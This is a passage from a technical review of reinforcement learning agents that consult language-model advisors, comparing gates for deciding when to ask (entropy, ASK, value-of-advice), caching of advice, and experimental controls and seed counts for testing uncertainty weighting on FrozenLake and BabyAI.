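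- Mistake correcting has the student announce its action, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising does the same, but the teacher guesses the student's action from its recent behavior.

They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the teacher's estimates of future reward for the best and the worst action. If all actions are equally good, the importance is zero.

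In Pac-Man, the student trained for 1,000 games and the teacher could give advice only 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, yet the advice sped up learning. Mistake correcting did best overall, and importance advising was usually slightly better than early advising. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the teacher guessed the student's actions well, but it fell slightly behind importance advising for a student whose actions the teacher predicted correctly only 61% of the time. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, where states differ less in importance. For each pair of agents, Torrey and Taylor reported results for the best of ten importance thresholds, which favored the other methods over early advising, the only one without a threshold to tune.

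These rules don't transfer easily to a language model. Mistake correcting reduces the amount of advice given, but it wouldn't reduce the number of calls, because the agent has to call the model to find out whether its advice differs from the action the agent intends to take. Importance advising relies on the teacher's Q-values, which a language model doesn't have. The agent could use its own, but these are poor early in training. The formula can also mark a state as important when advice wouldn't change the student's action. If four actions are worth 1 and the fifth is worth −10, the importance is 11, even for a student that already avoids the fifth.

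Later work replaced fixed rules with learned ones. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained the teacher to decide when to use its advice budget. They also found that choosing the best teacher depends on both its average score and the variance of its scores relative to that average. In a 2020 method by da Silva and colleagues, the student decided when to ask an expert for advice. It asked when its uncertainty was high, as measured by the disagreement among several value estimates.

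### Learning when to ask

An agent can also treat asking as an action and learn when to take it. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), a chatbot used a separate yes-or-no policy to decide whether to ask its human teacher a question before answering. Each question carried a penalty, without which the chatbot would gain by always asking. With the penalty, it should answer without asking when it is confident, and also when the question it must answer is so hard that the teacher's reply is unlikely to help. A rule based only on the chatbot's uncertainty would trigger a question in the second case.

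*Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (2023) applied the idea to language-model advisors in a method called When2Ask. The language model gives high-level instructions, such as which object to fetch, and the agent carries them out with ready-made skills. At each step, a learned gate decides whether to continue with the current instruction or ask for a new one. Training penalizes the gate when the reply repeats the current instruction. In MiniGrid and the Habitat home simulator, the trained gate solved tasks with few calls to the language model.

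The penalty trains the gate to predict when a call will change the plan, for instance after the agent has opened a door and found a new room. The new plan can be worse than the old one, so the gate also needs the task's rewards to learn which changes help. If those rewards are very rare, training the gate requires the same slow search that the advice was meant to shorten.

### Asking when the policy is undecided

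An entropy gate requires no training. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini applied one to an agent that learned from images of FrozenLake, using a fixed 8×8 map with slipping turned off. The advisor was Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model.

The gate lets advice through only when the entropy of the agent's policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.9 and a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.1. With four actions, the entropy condition means that no action has a probability above about 50%. An untrained agent meets this condition almost everywhere, so without the random condition it would follow the advisor at nearly every step. The random condition limits advice to about one in ten uncertain steps.

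All five advised runs learned to reach the goal reliably, while some of the runs without advice stayed near zero throughout training. The agent stopped asking for advice after about 18,000 of its 500,000 steps, and training took only slightly longer with advice, about 90 minutes instead of 85.

Gemma failed completely when it controlled the agent alone, which makes the success of the advised runs harder to explain. Merler and colleagues suggest that individual pieces of advice can be useful even if the advisor can't complete the whole route, and that the agent learns from rewards not to repeat bad ones. This is plausible, since an advisor that often suggests moving towards the goal would help an agent that moves almost at random. But any change in the early moves might have freed the stuck runs. The study has no run that tests this by replacing the advice with random actions at the same steps.

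SAGE, the later method by Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, adds the imitation loss that its agent needed to learn CardMaze.

### ASK on familiar map sizes

*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for a different purpose. In its method, Adaptive Safety through Knowledge (ASK), an already trained agent asks for help only when it meets an unfamiliar situation, and it never learns from the advice.

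At every step, ASK runs the agent's network 100 times, with dropout switching off 20% of its units. If the entropy of the averaged action probabilities reaches a threshold, the agent asks a language model. ASK uses dropout to measure the agent's uncertainty, whereas the BERT studies used it to measure the advisor's.

The prompt gives the coordinates of the agent and the goal, the four neighboring squares, and the squares two steps away in each direction. It also includes the agent's own choice, presented as a suggestion from an autopilot. The language model should replace this choice if it looks unsafe. If several moves are safe, it should choose the one that brings the agent closest to the goal. It may reply only with an action. If the reply isn't a valid action, the agent keeps its own choice.

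Monteiro and colleagues generated 300 FrozenLake maps of each size, with holes in different places, and split them equally among training, tuning and testing. The ice wasn't slippery, and the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the success rate. They trained PPO agents for 20 million steps and tested seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as advisors. For each model and map size, they chose a threshold using an automatic search with only ten attempts.

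In one experiment, the test maps were the same size as the training maps but had holes in new positions. In the other, agents trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes.

| Advisor | Same size, 6×6 | Same size, 7×7 | Same size, 8×8 | Smaller, 4×4 | Smaller, 5×5 | Smaller, 6×6 | Smaller, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
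| 0.5B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 32B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 72B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

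Advice did not improve the reward on maps of the same size. With 100 episodes, differences of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Advice from the 3B model lowered the reward on the 8×8 maps, from 0.79 to 0.71 in the test and from 0.75 to 0.48 on the tuning maps.

Most of the calls were wasted. On the 7×7 maps, the agent consulted the 32B model at 57% of steps, and the model never changed the agent's action. The 14B model had the opposite problem, overruling the agent in about three of every four consultations on the 8×8 maps. The agent consulted it at 4.3% of steps, and its advice changed the action at 3.2% of steps. Monteiro and colleagues read the 3.2% as a share of consultations, but in other rows the consultation and change rates are almost identical (61.68% and 61.68%, or 86.76% and 86.75%), which makes sense only if both are shares of all steps.

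The tuned thresholds fit this pattern. Out of a possible maximum of ln 4, or 1.39, they averaged between 0.94 and 1.08 across map sizes for the 3B, 7B and 14B models, and 0.48 for the 72B model. A good threshold depends on the advisor's quality as well as the agent's uncertainty, so a developer who changes advisors has to tune it again.

### A gate that was always open

The results on smaller maps look much better. The agent almost never reached the goal alone, but with the 32B or 72B language model it succeeded 95% of the time on 4×4 maps. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the agent and a large enough language model can together succeed at tasks where each fails alone.

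However, the agent consulted the language model at every step in all of these tests, across seven models and four map sizes. Always asking would have produced the same results, so they don't show that the gate picked good moments to ask.

Always asking was arguably the right decision, since the agent was useless on these maps, but the tuning results make it doubtful that the gate detected this. On the 7×7 tuning maps, the agent never consulted the 32B model and earned nothing. On the 7×7 test maps, it consulted the same model at every step and earned 0.58. Both sets came from the same generator, so a single threshold is unlikely to have produced both rates, and the tests probably used a much lower one.

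The evidence that language models fail alone is also weak. Monteiro and colleagues report runs without the agent only for maps of the same size. In those runs, the language models scored near zero on the test maps, but their best scores on the tuning maps were between 0.60 and 0.80. They had not been trained on either set, so they should have scored about equally well on both, as the PPO agents did. The paper also lacks a test of the 32B model alone on the smaller maps, where it already controlled every step and changed about half of the agent's choices. Most or all of the 95% may therefore be due to the model alone.

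### Uncertainty without decision value

Even a gate that opens at the right level of uncertainty can waste calls. Suppose an agent has three estimates of the future reward for going forward or left, and treats them as equally likely to be right. It is in one of two places:

| Estimate | Unfamiliar room, forward | Unfamiliar room, left | Beside a hole, forward | Beside a hole, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
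| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Advice has no value in the unfamiliar room, because going forward is better by 0.1 in all three estimates and even a perfect advisor could only confirm that choice. A gate based on the agent's uncertainty about rewards would still make the agent ask there first, since the standard deviation for going forward is 0.24 in the room and 0.14 beside the hole. If the agent always follows an advisor that is right 80% of the time, asking in the room lowers its expected reward by 0.02, and the penalty for the call lowers it further.

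Beside the hole, the estimates differ on which action is better. Without advice, the agent expects 0.4 from either action. With a perfect advisor, it would take the better action under each estimate and average (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.467, so the advice is worth 0.067. If the advisor is right only 80% of the time, the advice is worth 0.04. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the agent should ask the perfect advisor but not the less accurate one.

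A policy's entropy can mislead in the same way. If turning left and turning right are equally good, a fully trained agent may keep giving them similar probabilities, and an entropy gate with a low threshold would keep triggering requests for advice on which way to turn.

### Putting a price on a reply

The value-of-advice gate that Shihab and colleagues published in September 2026 tries to estimate this value before every call. It works as follows:

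1. The agent chooses the action it would take without asking, a₀.
2. A small model, trained on earlier replies, predicts the probability p(y) of each possible reply y. One possible reply is text that the parser can't read.
3. For each reply, the gate works out the action d(y) that the agent would take after receiving it. This is the advised action if it would pass a safety check and the agent rates it at least as highly as its own choice. Otherwise it is the agent's own choice.
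4. The gate estimates the gain from asking, Δ = Σ p(y) × V(d(y)) − V(a₀), where V is the average of the agent's value estimates.
5. The agent asks only if Δ − β ≥ c, where β is a margin for errors in the estimate and c is the price of a call, and only if it has calls left in its budget.

After a real reply arrives, the agent runs the safety check again before it acts. Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on an action's value. The advised action a passes if

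L(a) ≥ max U(b) − ε,

where the maximum is over all actions b, including a itself, and ε is the loss that the developer will tolerate. If the bounds are right, the advised action is at most ε worse than the best one.

Suppose the agent estimates that "forward" is worth between 0.45 and 0.55 and that no other action can be worth more than 0.60. With ε = 0.25, "forward" passes the check because 0.45 is above 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. With ε = 0.1, it fails because 0.45 is below 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.50, although it may well be the best action. An action whose range is wider than ε cannot pass. These ranges are widest early in training, so the check tends to reject good advice when advice would help the agent most.

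The estimate of Δ also has a weakness in the version that Shihab and colleagues tested with real language models. They treat a reply as a proposed action, not as evidence about the environment, because they have no reliable model of how replies depend on the facts. A reply therefore doesn't change the agent's value estimates. Beside the hole, the agent would still rate both actions at 0.4, so the estimated gain would be zero instead of 0.067.

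If the agent's plan for later steps doesn't depend on the reply, this version gives a positive gain only when the agent is about to take an action it rates below another, for example because it is exploring. The agent could then switch to the higher-rated action without asking for advice. The formula leaves out the best reason to ask, which is that the advisor may know something the agent doesn't. Shihab and colleagues could include this reason in an artificial task where they knew how replies depended on the facts. With 12 calls to the advisor, the agent's return was 0.620 when it updated its beliefs and 0.566 when it didn't, compared with 0.457 with no calls.

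### Results on BabyAI

The main tests used two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, in which the agent must walk to an object. The advisors were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each method ran with 20 seeds for 60 episodes, with at most 60 calls per episode. All agents began from the same partly trained state. The table gives the results for the smaller advisor, with calls totaled over all 60 episodes.

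| Method | GoToObj return | GoToObj calls | GoToLocal return | GoToLocal calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Uncertainty gate like ASK's | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Value gate, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Value gate, calibrated margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |
| Value gate, provable margin | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |

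Constant advice made the agent clearly worse on both tasks, because mediocre suggestions overrode a policy that was improving. With the uncertainty gate, the agent asked far less often but still did no better than when it never asked. In an earlier set of runs, the same kind of gate stayed open, as ASK's did, and the agent made 3,362 calls, almost one per step.

On GoToObj, the value gate with a calibrated margin achieved a return 0.029 ± 0.016 (95% interval) higher than never asking, with little more than one call per episode. The larger advisor gave almost the same result, a return of 0.123 with 82 calls. All of these returns are low, so even the best agents were far from mastering the task. On GoToLocal, neither advisor produced a gain, and despite this the gate continued to make about one call per episode.

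Shihab and colleagues then checked whether the gain came from asking in the right states. They compared the gate with two simple rules that made the same number of calls, one at random steps and the other as early as possible. The table shows the gate's advantage on GoToObj.

| Comparison | 1.5B advisor | 7B advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Calls at random steps | +0.019 ± 0.018 | +0.003 ± 0.017 |
| Calls as early as possible | +0.010 ± 0.018 | +0.009 ± 0.017 |

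The gate clearly beat random timing only with the smaller advisor, and it never clearly beat early calls. On GoToLocal, it had no clear advantage over either rule. In the main runs, the early rule alone beat never asking on GoToObj by 0.024 ± 0.017. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from a small amount of advice rather than from the choice of states. Torrey and Taylor's simplest rule, early advising, would have done about as well here. However, the early rule took its number of calls from the gate, and a developer without the gate would have to find a suitable number by trial.

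The value gate is better at adjusting how many calls it makes. When the price rose from 0 to 0.01, its calls on GoToObj fell from 4.16 to 0.56 per episode, and at 0.05 they stopped. An uncertainty gate's decisions don't depend on the price, so it made 57.4 calls per episode at every price tested. Across five BabyAI tasks, the value gate's return was within the margin of error of the return from the best fixed budget for each task. But it sometimes made more calls than needed. It made 224 calls on one task where the best fixed budget was 75, and about 90 on another that the agent could already solve alone.

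Choosing which states to ask about did work in a small artificial task where the researchers could calculate the exact value of a call. The gate gained 0.027 ± 0.007 over never asking, using 0.12 calls per episode compared with 7.8 for constant advice. This suggests that the value estimates are the main obstacle on BabyAI.

### Does the gain last?

Shihab and colleagues also trained agents on GoToObj for 500 episodes and conclude that the gate's advantage fades as the agent improves, as one would expect if advice mainly speeds up early learning. But their data are too noisy to show a decline. The average advantage was 0.015 after 60 episodes, 0.023 after 120, and 0.016 ± 0.022 after 500. The final value is too small to distinguish from zero, but it is about the same as the value after 60 episodes.

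The long run also used a slower exploration schedule. After 60 episodes, the agent still took about 84% of its actions at random, compared with 5% at the same point in the main experiment. The run therefore doesn't show how long the original gain of 0.029 would have lasted.

### How reliable the margin is

The margin β should keep the agent from requesting worthless replies. To set it, Shihab and colleagues copied the simulator at selected moments and ran it forward both with and without a call. The difference in return roughly measures the call's value, and they chose a margin that should cover the estimate's error in 90% of cases. This requires an environment that the developer can copy and restart at any moment, which rules out most physical robots.

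In a check on new cases, the margin covered 81% of errors overall but only 47% in states where the gate predicted a positive gain. Coverage in these states matters because they are the only ones where the agent may call the language model. The overall figure is higher because the advice often matches what the agent would do anyway, which makes the error zero. Setting a separate margin for states with a positive predicted gain raised their coverage to 85%, still below the target, and coverage in the worst groups was only 30% to 43%. The return didn't change measurably.

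There is also a margin that provably prevents calls with a negative net value if its assumptions hold. On BabyAI, this margin was about 2.14, which is more than any reply could be worth, so the agent never asked for advice.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

To test the safety check, Shihab and colleagues replaced half of the advisor's valid replies with plausible wrong actions. Without the check, the agent followed all of the wrong replies. With it, the agent followed about 47% of them and 65% of the correct ones.

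The check thus blocked about half of the bad advice, but also about a third of the good advice. Turning it off raised the return by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and by 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal, even though half of the advice was wrong. The blocked mistakes would probably have done little harm, since an agent that takes a wrong turn in these tasks can usually turn back. The same check might be worthwhile in a grid with holes.

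Changing the tolerance ε didn't solve the problem. At 0.05, no advice could pass the check, so the gate predicted no gain and made no calls. At 0.25, the agent followed 47% of the wrong replies, and at 0.5 it followed 72%. No setting reliably raised the return above that of an agent without the check.

### Reusing earlier advice

An agent that returns to the same state can reuse a stored reply instead of requesting a new one. Merler and colleagues' agent keeps a cache, a table that lists the advised action for each state it has asked about. Their fixed map has at most 256 different images (64 squares times four directions). The cache grew to about 120 entries, so roughly 120 calls were enough for a run of 500,000 steps. On a map this small, the cache probably saves more calls than the gate does.

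Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the value of a call whose reply the agent can reuse m times:

value ≥ η × m × (g − ε) − c.

Here η is the chance of a good reply, g is the loss from the agent's own action compared with the best one, ε is the loss that remains after good advice, and c is the penalty for asking. With η = 0.8, g = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.02, asking gives an expected net gain of 0.012 if the reply is used once and 0.30 if it is used ten times.

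The formula assumes that bad advice does no harm because the agent rejects it. If the agent accepts a bad reply, the cache repeats the mistake on every visit. Asking again would correct it only if the advisor's answers vary, and a language model tends to repeat its errors. Caching is therefore riskiest when the advisor is unsure, because its answers vary and the stored one may be wrong by chance. Storing several answers, as Merler and colleagues suggest for future work, would preserve this uncertainty. In their current method, the random condition in the gate limits the damage because the agent chooses its own action at about nine in ten uncertain steps.

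In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) had a student choose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing old advice. They point out that in a noisy environment, the student may need to take an advised action more than once to learn it. All three of their selection methods did significantly better than earlier methods that used each piece of advice only once, so reuse helps the agent learn as well as reducing calls to the teacher.

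Stored advice can also become outdated. If the goal moves, an entry that used to lead towards it may lead away from it. Shihab and colleagues' agent reuses an entry only if it passes the safety check and the agent rates it at least as highly as its own choice. In a controlled test, this kind of check accepted 18% of wrong replies, while a rule based only on low uncertainty accepted all of them. Their test with a moving goal was inconclusive because the agents had used nearly all their calls before the goal moved. An agent that relies on a cache in a changing environment has to save some of its calls for later.

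## Testing whether the uncertainty weighting helps

On BabyAI, a few early calls to the language model helped the agent about as much as calls timed using a careful value estimate. Uncertainty weighting could likewise help simply because it usually makes the agent follow the advisor less. With a mediocre advisor, that can help even if the uncertainty scores are unrelated to which advice is wrong. A test therefore has to separate the effect of following less advice from the effect of choosing which advice to follow.

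### The comparisons

| Comparison | How the agent uses advice | What it rules out if the real weighting does better |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Learns alone | The agent would have learned the task anyway |
| Constant advice | Follows the advisor at every step | The advisor can do the task without any weighting |
| Fixed weight | Gives the advisor the same weight everywhere, equal to the real method's average | The gain comes from trusting the advisor less overall |
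| Random queries | Asks as often as the real gate, at random steps | The gain comes from the number of calls |
| Early queries | Asks as often as the real gate, as early as possible | The gain comes from advice at the start of training |
| Shuffled scores | Gives each suggestion the uncertainty score of another state | The gain comes from anything except the match between scores and states |

A developer can run the test as follows:

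1. Before training, choose the measure of success and the main comparison, which should normally be real against shuffled scores.
2. Train every version from the same random seeds and for the same number of environment steps.
3. Record the advisor's weight at every step, the number of calls and, where an oracle exists, whether each suggestion was right.
4. At regular intervals, test the agent both with and without the advisor.
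5. Repeat the main comparison with deliberately wrong advice.

Counting steps instead of episodes matters because a failing agent has longer episodes. In Bhatta and colleagues' smaller grid, 1,000 episodes gave the unaided agent 49,147 steps of experience and the advised agent only 7,286. This extra experience favored the unaided agent, but it still performed worse than the advised one.

The two BERT studies each used a single seed, and neither has a fixed-weight or shuffled control. Both compare the full method with advice given without dropout. Averaging over dropout passes tends to spread out the probabilities, which lowers the average weight on the advice, so the comparison can't show whether a gain comes from better uncertainty scores or from giving the advice less weight overall.

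Matching the number of calls also takes care. Shihab and colleagues found that their random gate made 9 to 11% fewer calls than intended because some episodes ended early. In a second set of runs, they carried the missing calls over to later episodes, and the totals came within one call of each other.

### What shuffling removes

Shuffling the weights across states changes only which weight goes with which state. The advisor, its suggestions and the overall distribution of weights stay the same, so any loss of performance measures how much the agent benefited from matching each weight to its state.

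Suppose the agent spends half its steps in familiar rooms, where the advisor is right 95% of the time, and half in unfamiliar ones, where the advisor is right 55% of the time. Without the advisor, the agent is right 70% of the time in both. The uncertainty scores give the advisor a weight of 0.9 in familiar rooms and 0.1 in unfamiliar ones.

| Version | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Average |
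|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Constant advice | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Shuffled scores | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Real scores | 92.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

A paper that compared weighting by the real uncertainty scores only against giving no advice would report a gain of 10.5 points. Of those points, 8 come from the scores, and any weighting with the same average would produce the other 2.5.

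The fixed and shuffled versions match here because the weighted sum is linear. If the weight varies at random from step to step, each action's overall probability is the same as with the average weight. This is not true if the method multiplies probabilities. In a query gate, shuffled scores open the gate at random steps, so this control is the same as querying at random.

The replacement scores should come from other episodes at a similar stage of training, because neighboring steps often have similar scores and swapping those would preserve much of the information. A stricter version swaps scores only within the same subtask, such as reaching the door. This tests whether the scores provide information beyond the fact that advice near doors is generally poor.

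*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) applies this strict kind of control to language-model training. For each prompt, it shuffles the extra rewards among the responses that agree with the majority answer. The real rewards did better than the shuffled ones on three measures and slightly worse on two, so matching rewards to responses helped only on some measures.

Shihab and colleagues ran the closest test to a shuffled control among the studies of advised agents. Their gate predicts the advisor's reply in each state, and they replaced these predictions with either the overall frequency of each reply or equal probabilities. On GoToObj with the smaller advisor, the real predictions beat these replacements by 0.013 ± 0.017 and 0.014 ± 0.019, respectively, so the state-specific information had no clear benefit.

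### How many training runs

A training run counts as one piece of evidence, however many episodes it contains. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), runs of the same algorithm differ mainly because the agents start from different random settings and then have different experiences.

These differences are easy to mistake for an effect. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two identical algorithms over five runs each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had reported the same problem after splitting ten runs of one algorithm into two groups. A narrow interval doesn't rule out this mistake. In *CRAX* (2026), the interval on two tasks was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar results.

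Shihab and colleagues' gain on GoToObj, 0.029 ± 0.016 over 20 seeds, is a useful case to work through. They subtracted the unaided agent's return from the advised agent's for each seed and averaged the differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the half-width of a 95% interval as

half-width = t × s / √n,

where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation across seeds (here, of the differences) and t is a factor that grows when n is small. For 20 seeds t is 2.09, so s must be about 0.016 × √20 / 2.09 = 0.034. For 5 seeds t is 2.78, and the same spread gives a half-width of 2.78 × 0.034 / √5 = 0.042. Even without the larger t, the half-width would double to 0.032. The interval would include zero in both cases, so with five seeds nobody could tell this gain from no gain.

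With this spread, a gain measured over five seeds would have to exceed 0.042 to be significant, which is about 1.5 times the gain measured over 20 seeds. Small studies that report significant gains will therefore tend to overstate them. If the true gain is 0.029, about 13 seeds give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gain is half that, the same chance requires about 46 seeds.

Pairing the runs by seed makes a large difference to these numbers. The separate intervals for the two agents were ±0.014 and ±0.019. Without pairing, the half-width of the difference would have been √(0.014² + 0.019²), or about 0.024, and getting it back down to 0.016 would have taken about 43 seeds per version. For unpaired runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

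n = 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

runs per version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the requirement at 16 runs for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

The developer pairs the runs by starting run i of every version from the same random seed, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does with 50 seeds. A language model behind a closed interface weakens the pairing, because it may not give the same reply twice. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending the same request 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies each contained a different program, and only 18 of the 50 were exactly right.

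No single number of seeds is always safe. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 in the pilot study that estimates the spread of results, because a pilot with five can badly underestimate it. In one of their examples, this error would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 were needed. They also advise against using fewer than 20 seeds for bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the runs. With five seeds, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, calls for at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, but for ranking many algorithms across many environments, which is harder than making one paired comparison.

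Running all six controls also creates six chances of a false positive. If the comparisons are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. This is the reason to name the main comparison in advance and correct the rest for multiple testing.

### Random errors and consistent errors

A developer can test what happens when the advisor fails by deliberately corrupting its advice, but the result depends on the kind of error. Random corruption gives every reply the same chance of being replaced by a wrong action, regardless of earlier replies. For consistent corruption, the developer picks certain states in advance and always gives the same wrong action there.

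Suppose the advisor is otherwise perfect, the error rate is 30% in both tests, and the agent samples many replies in each state to estimate the advisor's probabilities for five actions:

| | Random corruption | Consistent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a state | 70% right, the rest spread over four wrong actions | All the same |
| Most common reply | Right in nearly every state | Wrong in 30% of states |
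| Scaled entropy | 0.64 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| Advisor's weight in the weighted sum | 0.36 | 1 |

Entropy weighting gives the advice too little weight under random corruption, since the most common reply is almost always right. Under consistent corruption, it gives wrong advice a weight of 1, so the agent never tries its own action in those states and can't discover the mistake. A system that passes the random test can therefore fail the consistent one completely. The consistent test is more realistic for language models, though Lin and colleagues' synthetic ranking errors were random.

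The test also has to introduce the errors before the system computes the uncertainty score. If a program swaps the action afterwards, the score still applies to the original suggestion, so it can't reflect the swap. One way to produce realistic errors is to exchange left and right in the state description, so that the advisor makes its own confident mistakes.

Shihab and colleagues tested repeated errors with a simulated advisor on a small artificial task. Without their safety check, 88% of all replies were both wrong and followed by the agent. The check reduced this share to 23%, but it also rejected 65% of the correct replies. The return barely changed, from 0.361 without the check to 0.368 with it. A test should therefore report the return as well as the shares of right and wrong advice that the agent follows.

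They also varied the advisor's reliability in a pilot on a small grid, with five seeds and no safety check:

| Advisor's reliability | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.18 |

The recovery in average return at 0% may come from just one more successful run, so it is weak evidence that an advisor that is always wrong does less harm than one that is sometimes right, for example because the agent learns to ignore it. Neighboring average returns differ by almost exactly one third, as they would if every run either succeeded with a return of 0.85 or failed with about −0.81. In that case, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3 of the five runs succeeded. Shihab and colleagues also rule out using these five-seed averages as evidence of significant differences.

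### Correct advice with adjustable uncertainty

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) varied the uncertainty of the advice while keeping the advice correct. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes on a 12×12 Frozen Lake map in which 20% of the squares were holes. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its total reward is the number of successful episodes. Each setting had 30 runs.

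Before training, the advisor rated squares once, on a scale from −2 (harmful) to +2 (beneficial). In one set of tests, the advisor was an oracle program that rated either every square or only the holes and the goal, which made up about 20% of the map. In the other, the advisor was one of the two researchers, who knew the whole map and rated 10% or 5% of the squares. The researchers then assigned the advice an uncertainty u between 0 and 0.8 and combined the advice with the agent's starting policy.

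The combination rule determines how much u matters. Suppose one of the agent's four moves leads into a hole rated −2, and the advisor hasn't rated the other three squares. The agent starts with a 25% chance of making that move. Under the study's formulas, the advice lowers this chance to 0% if u is 0, 8% if u is 0.2, and 22% if u is 0.8. The table gives the average total reward.

| Uncertainty u | Oracle, all squares | Oracle, holes and goal | Human, 10% | Human, 5% |
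|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A small amount of confident advice helped the agent more than a large amount of uncertain advice. Ratings for 5% of the squares with no uncertainty led to 8,051 successes, while ratings for the entire map with u at 0.8 led to 1,503. The unaided agent averaged 698 successes and a random one almost zero.

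Dagenais and David report that all four kinds of advice significantly beat no advice when u was 0.4 or less, but that the differences were not significant at 0.6 and above. The second result is hard to reconcile with their averages. Even if every run had scored either 0 or 10,000, the widest possible spread, an average of 5,094 would be significantly higher than one of 698 in an ordinary t-test with 30 runs per group.

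The study measures what an agent loses by distrusting good advice. It can't show whether uncertainty scores help the agent avoid bad advice, because the advice was equally good at every value of u. All the advice in a run had the same u, so shuffling the scores between squares would have changed nothing. Testing the weighting would require making some ratings wrong, then comparing a version that gives those ratings a higher u with one that gives a higher u to ratings chosen at random.

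### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Return falls as advice increases | The advice is often worse than the agent's own choice, or the agent learns badly from advised steps | Whether return also falls with perfect advice |
| The weight never moves | The scores are stuck at one end of their scale, so the method amounts to constant advice or none | The spread of scores for right and wrong suggestions |
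| The gain vanishes when the advice is removed | The advisor was doing the task and the agent learned little | The agent's return without the advisor throughout training |
| Calibration improves but return doesn't | The new scores rarely change an action, or the changes don't matter | The share of steps where old and new scores lead to different actions |

When return falls, testing the agent with a perfect advisor rules out bad advice as the cause. Without an imitation loss, Bonetta and colleagues' agent failed on LavaGap even with a perfect advisor, so the problem was how the agent learned.

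A return that doesn't fall can also be misleading. In Monteiro and colleagues' experiments, the agent consulted the smallest advisor at about half of all steps without losing reward. They credit this to well-placed uncertainty estimates, but the advice changed the agent's action at no more than 0.26% of steps, so it had little chance to do harm.

If the uncertainty weight never changes, two methods can produce matching results that look like independent confirmations of each other. In Shihab and colleagues' early runs, their uncertainty gate stayed open, and another gate with a threshold that differed by a factor of two made the same number of calls and earned the same return.

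Shihab and colleagues found that better calibration did not raise the return in BabyAI or on a small grid. On the grid, they compared two uncertainty estimates with calibration errors of 0.26 and 0.70. Agents using either estimate earned 0.85, which is apparently the return of a successful run, so the better-calibrated estimate could not have raised it. That estimate did reduce the number of calls to the language model from 65 to 52.
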